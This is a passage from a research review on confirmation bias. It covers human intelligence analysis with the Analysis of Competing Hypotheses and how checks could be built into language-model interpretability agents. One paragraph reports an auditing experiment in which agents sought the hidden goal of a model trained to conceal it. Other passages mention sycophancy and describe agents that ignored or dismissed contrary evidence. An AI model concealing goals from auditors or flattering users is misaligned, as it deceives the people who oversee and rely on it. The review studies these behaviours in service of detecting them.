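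The same paper describes two other experiments. In one, which Karvetski and Mandel ran with Irwin, people using ACH treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence, and did so more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. In the other, Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the British government teaches, using a scenario based on the false intelligence about Iraqi biological weapons. ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on how much the order of the evidence affected people's judgments. The experiment had about a 78% chance of detecting a large effect but only a 45% chance of detecting a medium one, so it might have missed a modest benefit.

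### Whether analysts show the bias at all

ACH can correct a bias only if its users have it. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets matrices with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, each already marked as consistent or inconsistent. The researchers designed the problems so that each person's choices would show which evidence they had counted. By this measure, 66% counted both kinds of evidence, 19% counted only consistent evidence, and 15% counted only inconsistent evidence, as ACH requires.

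The researchers also changed the credibility of the evidence in a way that should have reversed the answer. Almost everyone who weighed both kinds of evidence changed their choice, but just three of the nine who counted only contradictions did. Nine people are too few to prove much, but the result does not support Heuer's counting rule.

This experiment suggests that most analysts do not ignore contrary evidence when it is in front of them. But it could not have revealed the bias that Tolcott and Cheikes saw, because the researchers had already marked the evidence. The analysts could not interpret an unclear item as support for the explanation they favoured, or choose what to look for next.

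In another study, the same researchers tested the layout of the matrix on 161 university staff and students. They presented the same information in a matrix with hypotheses as columns, as in ACH, in a matrix with hypotheses as rows, or in paragraphs of text. Most people given columns or paragraphs counted only supporting evidence, but most of those given rows did not. Rows may be easier because people can read across and finish with one hypothesis before they start the next. Heuer had wanted analysts to do the opposite and compare every hypothesis against one item of evidence at a time.

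In an experiment by Maegherman and others, which Dhami, Belton and colleagues also describe, 191 law students read about a suspect and then chose which questions to investigate. Half had learned ACH, and the others had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than ones that could incriminate him, and their final estimates of his guilt were similar. Only about a third of the students trained in ACH used the matrix.

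### What did improve accuracy

Two calculations applied to the answers in the tribe experiment helped much more than ACH. The first, recalibration, replaces a person's probabilities with the closest set that adds up to 100%. If an analyst gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 20 points too high, so the calculation takes five points off each. Recalibration reduced the average error per tribe from 23 percentage points to 15, while simply dividing each probability by the total reduced it to 13.

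The second calculation averages several people's recalibrated answers. The average of all 50 analysts' answers had an error of 9 points, 61% less than the error of the original individual answers. Averaging just two or three people's answers produced most of the gain from averaging.

These improvements are less impressive when compared with very simple methods. An analyst who ignored the evidence and gave every tribe 25% would have had an error of 13.5 points, well below the average for the analysts' original answers. Repeating the tribes' shares of the population would have given an error of 9.5 points, almost as good as the average of all 50 analysts. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, because the average moves towards 25% for each tribe.

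Averages from larger groups of analysts also ranked the tribes more accurately, while averages of more random numbers did not, so averaging did more than make extreme answers moderate. The individual answers must therefore have contained some real information that differences between analysts had hidden. But the experiment used only one problem with one set of correct probabilities, so the gains could be very different in size on other problems.

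Training in probability may also help. In an earlier study by Mandel, which Karvetski and Mandel summarise, analysts gave probabilities for two hypotheses and then chose between them. Only 53% consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable, but 83% did after brief training in Bayesian reasoning.

### More favourable results

ACH did better in some of the earliest work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) cites a January 2000 study in which Folker, an air force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that ACH had a significant advantage. Cheikes and colleagues call his results mixed, because ACH helped analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not another.

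Pirolli, Good and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of a Computer Support Tool for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, tested whether software would make ACH work better. Of 25 students in an intelligence class at the Naval Postgraduate School, 12 used ACH on a computer and 13 used it on paper. The two groups considered similar numbers of hypotheses and items of evidence, and marked similar shares of their matrices as inconsistent. The software made the work less demanding, with an average workload of 3.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.1 on paper. Both groups thought ACH could help analysts. But everyone used ACH, so the experiment cannot show whether ACH improved their analysis.

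A parallel study at the American standards institute NIST did include work without ACH. Six naval reservists solved one problem in their usual way and then another with the software. They considered more hypotheses with the software and liked using it. They all used it second, so practice could account for some of the difference.

More recent favourable results concern other techniques. In *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning*, Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2021) compared unaided reasoning with a technique that had a fixed order of steps and with TRACE, a more flexible one that they had designed. Among American graduates recruited online, TRACE led to better reasoning than either alternative. In *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques*, groups of professional analysts wrote reports together on an online platform using a technique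 called Contending Analyses. These reports compared favourably with those the analysts produced using their organisations' normal methods. The platform changed both the technique and the way people worked together, so it is hard to say how much the technique contributed.

Both studies judged how well people reasoned, which matters to anyone who relies on a report. But a well-reasoned report can still reach the wrong conclusion. In the tribe experiment, people who used ACH were more thorough but no more accurate.

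### Why the results differ

People who use ACH often leave out parts of it. Of the 25 analysts trained for the tribe experiment, only five followed the rule of counting inconsistencies alone, while 19 also counted support. Dhami, Belton and Mandel mention that army intelligence officers in another study resisted ACH even after training and repeated instructions. Official guidance varies too. A British defence handbook tells analysts to score how probable each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores, so the totals reflect support as well as inconsistency.

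Some of the analysts' departures from Heuer's instructions were sensible, since counting support as well as contradictions uses more of the evidence. Their results therefore show how ACH performs when trained analysts use it, but are much weaker evidence about the method as Heuer wrote it.

Many of the samples were also very small. The battleship experiment had 24 people, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel describe one study of nine three-person groups and another of 27 junior engineers. Studies this small can miss a real benefit. They can also produce an impressive result by chance, especially when researchers divide the participants further, as Cheikes and colleagues did.

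Researchers also used the term "confirmation bias" for different things. Cheikes and colleagues measured how strongly people rated new evidence, Maegherman and colleagues measured which questions people asked, and Dhami and colleagues measured whether people counted contradictions. A person could do well on one measure and badly on another, so these findings don't necessarily conflict.

The type of task also matters. Problems with a known answer let researchers measure accuracy, but they usually require exact probabilities, which analysts seldom have. More realistic problems often have no known answer, so researchers have to measure consistency or the quality of the reasoning instead. Whitesmith's chapter *Predicting Serial Position Effects* combines the results of many experiments and finds that the effect of evidence order probably also depends on the amount and type of evidence, whether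 people must recall it, and whether they are accountable for their judgments.

*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) identified six experiments on ACH. It concludes that the technique as a whole has little or no benefit and may do harm, although some parts might help. It advises intelligence organisations not to make ACH compulsory. Mandel co-wrote both the review and several of the unfavourable studies, but Whitesmith and Maegherman also found no benefit.

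### The defenders' replies

Supporters of ACH can reasonably object that analysts never receive a list of four possible tribes with exact percentages. Dhami, Belton and Mandel reply that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to work on a harder one. Their reply is weaker than it sounds, because Heuer designed the matrix to hold more evidence than a person can keep in mind, and a problem with 12 characteristics on a page barely tests that. The battleship experiment, with 60 items, tested this better, and its results were mixed. An experiment with hundreds of items and a known answer would be better still.

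Heuer raised a different objection in a 2009 lecture, cited by Stromer-Galley and colleagues. He said that accuracy is a poor test, because judgments about uncertain events are only ever probable, and that researchers should assess the quality of the analysis. A single outcome is weak evidence about whether a careful 70% judgment was sound. But accuracy can be measured over many judgments, and in the tribe experiment the correct probabilities were known. A technique that made reasoning look better without making conclusions more accurate over time could give readers too much confidence in those conclusions.

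The best argument for ACH may be that it leaves a record. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer's chapter setting out the method, recommends it for controversial questions where analysts want to show what they considered and how they reached their judgment.

That record is useful only if it shows how the analyst decided, and it often didn't. Only one of the 25 ACH users in the tribe experiment applied the scoring scale consistently, and nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own revised matrix. A reviewer could have seen those mismatches, so the matrix had some value as a check. However, 16 of the 25 analysts without ACH also drew a matrix. The experiments measured what analysts concluded, not whether reviewers found more mistakes when they had a matrix to read, so the benefit of an audit trail is plausible but largely untested.

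### What carries over to language models

A language model can easily follow every step of ACH, including filling in all 48 cells for 12 results and four explanations, and a program can do the counting. This would rule out skipped steps as a reason for ACH's poor results, but following every step may not be enough to make it work. Karvetski and Mandel's participants had to complete each step on screen, and the software supplied the scores, but they still did no better than people without ACH.

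A written matrix could help an agent more than it helped people working on short problems, because it would preserve early results. Saved observations did this for Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent. The benefit would come from the record rather than from Heuer's rule for counting inconsistencies.

GPT-5-mini showed a similar gap between judging evidence and using it. It usually recognised that a fact weakened its conclusion but seldom revised the conclusion, much as ACH's users identified the useful characteristics without becoming more accurate. Developers can address this by having a program calculate the final probabilities from the model's individual ratings. Analysts could do the same with their own ratings, but they would then be using a different method from ACH.

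The ratings themselves may still be biased. People in the battleship experiment mostly agreed about which way the evidence pointed but scored it more generously when it supported their favourite explanation. An agent could likewise rate a contrary result as only slightly inconsistent with its favourite, even with every cell filled in and the program's arithmetic correct. A model can also fill in the matrix after it has settled on an answer, so a complete matrix doesn't prove that the evidence led to the conclusion.

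Recalibration is easy to apply to a model's probabilities, and it can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate, which matters when the agent decides whether to stop. But it leaves the explanations in the same order, so it cannot help an agent that ranks the wrong explanation first to pick the right one.

Averaging could change the favourite, but it works best when people make different mistakes. If n judgments each have an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is:

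σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

The study of three-person groups found that confirmation bias was stronger when members began with similar beliefs. Copies of one model may have a similar problem, because they share the same training and may well share the same misreading of a feature. Averaging judgments helps less when errors are shared, as some invented correlations show. If the errors of three analysts have a correlation of 0.2, averaging their judgments cuts the variance by 53%. If the errors of three copies of a model have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts it by only 13%, and no number of copies could cut it by more than 20%.

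The battleship result depends on very few people, so it doesn't establish that ACH would help weaker models more than stronger ones. Karvetski and Mandel suggest something similar about people, because a cumbersome procedure may distract good analysts from the problem itself, but they offer this as a hypothesis to test.

The largest difference is that an interpretability agent chooses its own evidence, whereas almost all of these experiments gave people a fixed set. Maegherman's students could choose their evidence, but even without ACH they mostly looked for evidence that could clear the suspect, so ACH had little bias to correct. The experiments therefore provide very little evidence on whether a matrix leads to better tests.

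## Practices that can be built into an agent loop

A developer can add a check at any of the four points where a favoured explanation can distort an agent's work. The easiest check to add is an instruction in the prompt, such as a request to look for disconfirming evidence, but the agent may not follow it. MAIA, for example, sometimes stopped early despite its instructions. The program that runs the loop can enforce a check by blocking a test, a change of belief or a final answer until the agent has completed a required step.

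### Keeping several explanations alive

An agent with only one explanation has little reason to choose a test that could favour another, and it will probably stop once that explanation fits. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's InterpAgent therefore keeps several. For each explanation, it writes 12 sentences that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It then scores each explanation on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and ranks it against the others. Any new explanation has to differ from the earlier ones in both meaning and structure. If two clearly different explanations do about equally well at the end, InterpAgent reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic.

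On 26 features, InterpAgent made 13 calls to a small language model per feature, compared with one call for a one-shot label. Each feature took about three minutes instead of seven seconds and cost about $0.006. At that rate, explaining a million features would cost roughly $6,000, about 30 times as much as one-shot labels, so the method suits features that somebody plans to rely on.

The evidence that it improves explanations is weak. A refined explanation came first about as often as a random ranking would predict, and Haklay and colleagues' agent listed three to five hypotheses in every round without beating a one-shot system. One reason may be that InterpAgent tests each explanation on sentences written for that explanation, so it may never try a sentence on which two rivals disagree. This also makes the scores hard to compare. Two of its explanations for one feature described informal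 French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. The sentences that should have activated the feature scored 2.53 standard deviations above the others for one explanation and 0.72 below them for the other. The choice of sentences probably caused most of that difference. Testing every explanation on the same sentences would avoid this.

The list may also contain only variations on one idea. For another feature, all four of InterpAgent's refined explanations involved scientific terms, mostly from pharmacology and geometry. All four ranked below the one-shot label and below "coding snippets and equations", an explanation from a different part of the system.

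An agent can list the right alternative explanation and then dismiss it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro concluded that it had refuted a hypothesis because no classifier exceeded 85% accuracy on data it had generated. The agent correctly noted that its data might be harder than real data, but then rejected this explanation with three irrelevant arguments. An earlier version of the data, with a stronger signal, had given 100% accuracy. A program could have required the agent to test the alternative before accepting the conclusion.

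Agents also need help choosing tests that separate the explanations on their list. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent could block or boost genes and observe three traits, then had to name the fault. This resembles circuit analysis, in which an agent looks for the component that produces an effect. The researchers could simulate every possible fault, so they knew which experiments would separate the true fault from others that fitted the initial symptoms. In the 43 organisms where such experiments existed, agents chose one 24.1% of the time, compared with 19.2% for random choices.

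An agent that lists rivals should therefore leave the choice of test to a program that ranks tests by expected information gain. Pushing a suspected cause in both directions may also help. Agents named the true fault in 71% of sessions where they had both raised and lowered the true cause, and in 4% of sessions where they had pushed it only one way. These figures may overstate the benefit, because an agent that already suspects the right cause is more likely to test it thoroughly. The equivalent for a feature is to steer it both up and down.

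### Writing down what each rival predicts

The agents in that experiment usually found the evidence they needed. In 91% of sessions on the 43 organisms, they ran at least one experiment that counted against a rival fault, but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. One agent tested a gene in three different ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than a fault in that gene, but the agent still blamed the gene 14 experiments later.

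Writing down predictions before a test makes it harder to misread a result or explain it away. For "The insurer asked for the dashcam footage", the agent would record that only B (recorded evidence) predicts activation, and how strong an activation has to be to count. The program stores this record, runs the sentence and compares the result with the prediction. This adds one short model call for each explanation and batch of tests.

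Gogleva and colleagues tested how much such predictions help. They gave all seven models the same 43 experimental logs, with a median of 22 experiments each, and two faults to choose between. The models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time when the log included what each fault predicted for every experiment, and 51% to 74% of the time when it didn't. They almost never answered that the evidence was inconclusive, so guessing would have given about 50%.

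The simulator supplied the predictions in this experiment, so they were correct. An agent would have to write its own, and the drop in accuracy suggests that the models were bad at this. The result shows that correct predictions are very useful, but not that asking a model to write predictions would help as much. Predictions should be easier to write for a text feature, because the model only has to judge, for example, whether a sentence about dashcam footage concerns recorded evidence. Predicting the effect of switching off part of a circuit is harder, since other parts may compensate.

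A shorter version of the experiment suggests that explicit predictions can also keep a model from favoring its working hypothesis. Gogleva and colleagues assigned each model a hypothesis, showed it one decisive result along with both predictions, and asked whether to keep the hypothesis or change it. Six of the seven models were right at least 94% of the time, both when the result supported the hypothesis and when it contradicted it. The seventh, DeepSeek V3, almost always gave up a contradicted hypothesis but kept a supported one only 74% of the time.

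The models did much worse when a result was uninformative. If the two predictions differed by less than the measurement noise, the models recognised this only 30% to 53% of the time, and usually picked whichever prediction was closer to the result. A program can prevent this mistake by ignoring any difference smaller than a limit set before the test.

### Hiding the favoured explanation

Scientists in other fields hide information from themselves to avoid reading their expectations into a result. Particle physicists often have software add a secret number to their result, and remove it only after they have decided how to analyse the data. Some forensic laboratories use sequential unmasking, in which an examiner records the details of a fingerprint from a crime scene before seeing the suspect's print.

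MAIA's image-to-text tool applies the same principle by having a fresh copy of the language model describe the images. MIT CSAIL presents the tool as a remedy for confirmation bias but reports no measurements of its effect. A developer could measure the effect by having an informed and an uninformed copy describe the same images.

For a feature in a language model, the fresh copy could receive sentences in random order with their activations, and describe what the strongly activating ones have in common. This takes one extra call per batch. The program should make that call every time, whereas MAIA could choose when to make it.

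The original agent still chooses the inputs, so even a neutral description of ten sentences about police videos won't show that the set was one-sided. Image titles can also reveal the favoured explanation to the describing model. In one later version of MAIA's tool, the agent supplies a title for each image, and the documentation's example uses the prompt that generated the image as its title. If a title such as "a man wearing a bow tie" were passed to the describing model, it would show what the agent was testing.

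An agent loop can combine written predictions with blind description. The agent first writes down its predictions, then a fresh copy that hasn't seen them describes the results, and the program compares the description with the predictions. When the result is just a number, the program doesn't need a description.

### Tying every change of belief to a result

A ledger can stop an agent from losing contrary evidence or changing its confidence without a reason. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built one called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent enters each hypothesis with a starting probability and an observable prediction. It can change that probability only by attaching a result and explaining why the result is trustworthy. The program accepts a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less. It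 never deletes an entry, and it doesn't let the agent refine or merge a hypothesis that has no evidence attached.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on questions about crystal structures, such as which structure gives a family of compounds the lowest energy in a fixed computer model, and why. In three runs with the ledger, the agent regularly updated its beliefs after getting evidence. An agent built on the same language model, GPT-5.5, but with an ordinary planning loop spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. This difference is partly due to the tools, because only the first agent had one for recording beliefs. The researchers did not compare the accuracy of the two agents' conclusions.

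Some beliefs changed direction under the protocol. One hypothesis's probability fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and another's rose from 0.45 to 0.83. But every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. The agent may have given high probabilities only to good hypotheses, or it may have tested the hypotheses it favoured less rigorously than it should have.

The protocol allows the second possibility because the agent chooses each new probability and certifies its own evidence. A biased agent could attach a contrary result and lower its belief by one percentage point. Hypotheses that the agent made by merging earlier ones also started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support. A program, rather than the agent, could calculate each new probability from the predictions that the agent wrote down for each rival.

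A ledger's usefulness also depends on the model's ability to use it. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved on average. In one of its three runs, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

The record may be more useful to the people who check the agent's work. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), eight scientists reviewed a research report containing deliberately inserted errors. Four had only the report and its code, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four could also question an agent with access to the full record of the research, and found an average of 3.5 each. The groups were very small, and the agent's help may have mattered as much as the record, but this result supports keeping an audit trail more directly than the experiments with analysts did.

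### Running several agents separately

Another way to deal with anchoring is to run several agents, each starting from scratch. Each may still stick to its first hypothesis, but those hypotheses may differ.

In 2025, Anthropic tested an investigator agent that had to discover the hidden goal of a model trained to keep it secret. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time and often fixated on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this task to develop the agents, so the rates could be lower on a new one.

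The improvement does not mean that any single agent became less biased. *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds* (2026), which uses groups of small agents to find faults in virtual worlds, gives the probability that at least one of K independent runs succeeds, where each has probability ρ:

P = 1 − (1 − ρ)^K

With ρ at 13%, at least one of four runs would succeed 43% of the time. Four ordinary attempts and a perfect way to recognise the right answer could therefore explain the whole gain.

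The formula assumes that runs are independent, but runs of the same model often aren't. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes agents that looked for ways to correct unwanted behaviour in models. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98% of the methods they proposed used the same published technique. Suppose an agent explains 20% of features correctly in each run. If it had an independent 20% chance on every feature, five runs would find the right explanation at least once for 67% of features. If it always succeeded on the same features and failed on the rest, five runs would still explain only 20%. Giving each run a different sample of activating examples or a different language model should make the runs more varied.

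Sharing findings too early can undo that variety. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), parallel agents exchange their conclusions after every research cycle. The system can also clear the agents' histories and memory at intervals so that earlier context does not bias later work, but it keeps the best program. An interpretability system could instead keep the experimental results and discard the favoured explanation.

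A person or a model then has to combine the findings. In the system for virtual worlds, a stronger model reviews each run separately, then reviews all the candidates together to merge duplicates and remove false alarms. *DeepFact* (2026) offers some evidence that this kind of review helps. When one agent judged between its own answer and another agent's, the result was more accurate than the other agent's answer alone, even when the judge was the weaker of the two. The gain seemed to depend on the available evidence rather than the judge's skill. A reviewer of interpretability runs should therefore be able to order a new test when two runs disagree, rather than rely on a majority vote, which would favour any mistake that most copies share.

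### Testing the conclusion on new inputs

An agent can also test its final explanation on inputs it has never seen and reopen the investigation if the explanation fails. SAIA, the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, does this when it looks for visual details that a vision model relies on, such as a classroom that makes the model more likely to recognise a teacher.

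SAIA first works much as MAIA does. Once it reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes ten image descriptions that should produce high scores if the conclusion is right, and ten that should produce low ones. Both sets include the object, but only the first includes the detail that SAIA concluded raises the score. An image generator creates the images and the classifier scores them. If the two sets' average scores are not far enough apart, SAIA has to investigate again.

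The instructions for the next round include two sensible protections against confirmation bias. They present SAIA's conclusion as the proposal of "a fellow scientist". This may make the conclusion easier to abandon, since models change an answer more readily when they cannot see that it was theirs. SAIA must also group all the high-scoring images together, whether or not its explanation predicted their scores. The developers did not test either instruction separately.

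SAIA can run up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

To test SAIA, its developers built 130 classifiers with known dependencies of 18 kinds. Each combined an object detector with a second model that checked for a particular detail and reduced the score if the detail was missing. For example, a bird detector might give its full score only when the background was a beach. The developers measured how well each explanation predicted high and low scores on 20 new images. SAIA's explanations generally improved from round to round, and predicted the scores better than those of a MAIA-style agent with the same language model and tools.

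SAIA also beat a group of ten independent MAIA-style runs, which shows that its improvement did not come only from having more attempts. The developers call this group a multi-agent ensemble, but they did not pool the runs' findings. They kept only the explanation from the run that predicted the scores best.

SAIA's own check is very similar to the test its developers used to grade it, which could exaggerate its advantage over a single MAIA-style run. They therefore also had GPT-4 judge which of two explanations was closer to the true dependency. For classifiers with strong dependencies, SAIA had a modest advantage, with GPT-4 choosing its explanation over each alternative 59% to 62% of the time.

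SAIA did worse on counter-stereotypical classifiers, such as one that recognised an apron more readily when a man wore it, though its scores still rose over the rounds. The developers suspect that the language model's expectations introduced confirmation bias, but the image generator may also have contributed. When asked for a person wearing a tie, it almost always drew a man, so SAIA would have had few images of women to learn from. In a separate experiment, the developers varied how often the generator drew men while SAIA studied a tie detector that relied on a man being present. SAIA always found the dependency but needed more rounds when the generator drew men more often.

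The developers also built ten classifiers that depended on two details. Five needed both (for example, a bench that was wooden and on a beach), while the other five needed only one of the two.

| | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both required: SAIA | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Both required: MAIA-style agent | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Either sufficient: SAIA | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Either sufficient: MAIA-style agent | 60% | 40% | 0% |

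Each row covers only five classifiers, so 80% means four of them. Even so, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 80% versus 0% only about one time in twenty.

Klayman and Ha's analysis of positive tests helps explain the pattern. If a classifier responds only to benches that are both wooden and on a beach, the explanation "wooden benches" is too broad. Some images expected to score high will show wooden benches elsewhere, and their low scores will reveal the mistake. If the classifier responds to benches that are either wooden or on a beach, the same explanation is too narrow. It can still easily pass, because every wooden bench scores high and other benches score low unless the generator happens to put them on a beach.

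SAIA's developers suggest that it stopped after finding one detail. That can explain only one of the four failures, since in the other three it found neither detail. For the bench classifier, it settled on traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings, which are often wooden. A better check would add positive target tests, which use inputs already known to activate the target.

The check also relies on generated images, which can give different results from real photographs. SAIA concluded that the vision model CLIP relied on a particular detail to recognise wine glasses. Generated images with that detail scored 0.06 higher than those without it, but the gap was only 0.01 in real photographs. For the object detector YOLOv8, which SAIA found to rely on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians, the gap was larger in real photographs (0.42) than in generated images (0.21). For language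 models, real text could serve as a similar second check.

### Stopping only when the rivals have failed

SAIA's check tests whether an explanation is good enough, not whether it is better than the alternatives. InterpAgent comes somewhat closer to making that comparison. It stops when the same explanation stays on top for several rounds, its average rank hardly improves, and new sentences that should not activate the feature produce no further counterexamples. But the same explanation could stay on top because InterpAgent generated no serious competitor.

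A stricter rule would let the agent stop only when the evidence favoured its explanation over every rival by a fixed amount, such as 20 to 1. Suppose two rival explanations start out equally probable, and each, if true, would predict test results correctly nine times in ten. One test on which they disagree gives odds of 9 to 1, which is not enough. A second test favouring the same explanation raises the odds to 81 to 1, provided its sentence differs enough from the first for the results to be independent. The rule therefore makes the agent repeat an important result without a separate instruction.

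The agent also needs a limit on testing, because some rival explanations predict the same result for every test it can run. Gogleva and colleagues found that no available experiment could identify the fault in seven of their 60 organisms. When the agent reaches its limit, it should report all the surviving explanations with their probabilities instead of choosing one. To someone building an alarm, knowing that B and C are both still possible is more useful than a confident guess.

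Ruling out rival explanations often adds only a moderate amount of work. In 39 organisms, other faults also fitted the symptoms but experiments could rule them all out. A single experiment was enough in 24 of these.

An agent could satisfy the rule by listing weak rival explanations. Taking the rivals from separate runs would make this harder. The program should also let the agent add explanations when a result was improbable under every listed explanation and a differently worded sentence produces the same result.

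No published comparison isolates the effect of such a rule on an interpretability agent. The closest evidence is from SAIA, which also must pass a check before stopping, but its advantage may come as much from the new evidence in each round as from the stopping rule.

### Whether scaffolds can make a difference

All of these practices change the scaffold, which explained very little of agents' success in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues. But that study compared only two general-purpose scaffolds, and neither enforced such checks.

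Adding a specific step has had much larger effects with the same language model. Supplying correct predictions raised every model's accuracy on Gogleva and colleagues' logs. In 20 Questions, models found far more targets when a program calculated which question to ask. Self-evaluation let SAIA find both details in four of five classifiers where a MAIA-style agent never did.

These changes either gave the model something it lacked, such as new results or correct predictions, or took over a calculation it did badly. There is much less evidence for scaffolds that only prompt the model to reason more carefully.

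However, these experiments measured how often agents found the right answer, which is not a direct measure of bias. An agent could improve by gathering more evidence while still favouring its first explanation. Most of the experiments used models much weaker than the best available in late 2026. Stronger models may need fewer checks, but may also use them better. GPT-5.5 resolved every hypothesis in its ledger, while the weaker models often did not.

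### A combined loop

The loop below combines the best-supported practices with a few untested steps that connect them. "Tested" means an experiment compared results with and without the step, or a very similar one, though often in a different task. "Partly tested" means the evidence comes from a weaker comparison or from a version of the step that differs in an important way. Nobody has tested the whole loop on a feature in a language model.

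```
run several agents separately, each with different examples  # tested: hidden goals
rivals = all their explanations, with duplicates merged      # partly tested

while budget remains:
    propose tests on which the rivals disagree,
        including near misses                                # partly tested
    for each test and each rival:
        a model estimates the chance of a response           # tested: 20 Questions
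    a program picks the test with the most expected
        information                                          # tested: 20 Questions
    save the predictions and the cut-off for a response      # partly tested
    run the test
    if the result needs describing:
        a model that has not seen the rivals describes it    # untested
    a program updates the odds from the saved predictions    # tested: 20 Questions
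    add the result to a permanent ledger                     # partly tested

    if the result was improbable under every rival:
        repeat the test with different wording
        if it happens again: add new rivals                  # untested

    if one explanation leads every rival by 20 to 1:         # untested
        check it on new inputs from a separate model         # tested: vision models
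        check it on known activating inputs it leaves out    # untested
        if it passes both checks: report it and stop
        otherwise: add new rivals and continue

report every surviving explanation with its probability      # untested
```

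## How to test whether an agent avoids the bias

Developers usually grade an interpretability agent on its final explanation. They can't tell from that grade whether the agent weighed its evidence fairly, because an agent can also reach a correct explanation by remembering it, guessing it or sticking with a first hypothesis that happened to be right. To test for fair weighing, a developer has to change the evidence, its order or the agent's starting hypothesis, and check whether the conclusion changes as it should.

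### Why a correct explanation is not enough

Zhang and Li (2026) prove in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that a grader who sees only one run can't tell whether the agent followed its evidence. Even a full record of the run, with every tool call, every result and the final answer, could have come from either an agent that follows its evidence or one that would have given the same answer whatever the data showed. Both behave identically on the data they received, so the grader has to give them the same grade. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

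The proof shows only that such a pair of agents is possible, but real agents sometimes behave like the stubborn one. Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1, the gene that identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels), from a dataset, then asked an agent which gene identifies those cells in the dataset. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but answered PECAM1 anyway, calling it "the only option left", and its answer received full marks on the benchmark.

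### Keeping, withdrawing and reversing the evidence

Zhang and Li's remedy is to run the same agent on several versions of the data. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, each of which a simple statistic could answer from the data, and made three kinds of edit:

- To keep the evidence, they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the samples, which leaves the supported answer unchanged.
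- To withdraw it, they removed what the answer depends on, for example by deleting a gene.
- To reverse it, they made the data support another option, for example by moving a gene's activity to a different type of cell.

The researchers chose the statistic in advance and recomputed it after every edit, so they knew the right response to each version. They also had to remove clues from the files, because during development one agent had discovered a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file.

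Their main measure is evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA), the share of runs that pass three conditions at once:

EGA = P(correct on the original data, and changes or flags its answer when the evidence is withdrawn, and gives the new answer when the evidence is reversed)

| Agent's model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
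| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| Average | 95% | 83% | 61% | 41% |

Sonnet 5 answered every question correctly and had the lowest EGA, while Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate and had the highest EGA. Random variation can't explain the low scores, since agents gave the same answer 98% of the time after a harmless shuffle, as often as when they reran the original data. In 35% of the runs with withdrawn evidence, agents said that the data were not enough to decide the question, but they still gave the original answer in 84% of those runs. This is probably partly because the multiple-choice format forced them to pick an answer.

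Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, but accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents had therefore been able to analyse the data all along, and had most likely ignored it because they recalled competing knowledge when they saw the gene names.

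This may not be confirmation bias, because a biologist who knows what PECAM1 does would have good reason to suspect a mislabelled file. But most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, and agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary only slightly more often (67%). A more important limitation is that each run began with the data already altered, so the experiment tests whether agents can override beliefs from training, but not whether they hold on to an explanation they formed from their own early results.

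A developer could reverse the evidence for an interpretability agent by having its tools return one feature's activations under another feature's number. Giving attention heads random labels, like hiding gene names, would prevent an agent from identifying the parts of a published circuit from memory. The noise that Haklay and colleagues added to their results is a weaker test because it removes evidence without pointing to a different answer.

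### Targets with known answers

Reversing evidence and most other tests of bias require knowing which explanation the evidence supports. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) met this need in *FIND* by writing more than 2,000 functions for agents to explain. Some do arithmetic or rearrange letters. Others imitate parts of a language model, for example by giving a high score to any word connected with road transport. The agent can run a function on any input but can't see the function's code.

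An agent that tests only one side of its explanation can get some of the functions wrong. One function returns the capital of any country outside South America, so the explanation "returns the capital" is too broad, and only a positive test such as Peru will expose the error. Another responds to words about either time or winter sports. An agent that has found only the time words has too narrow an explanation and needs a negative test to find the rest.

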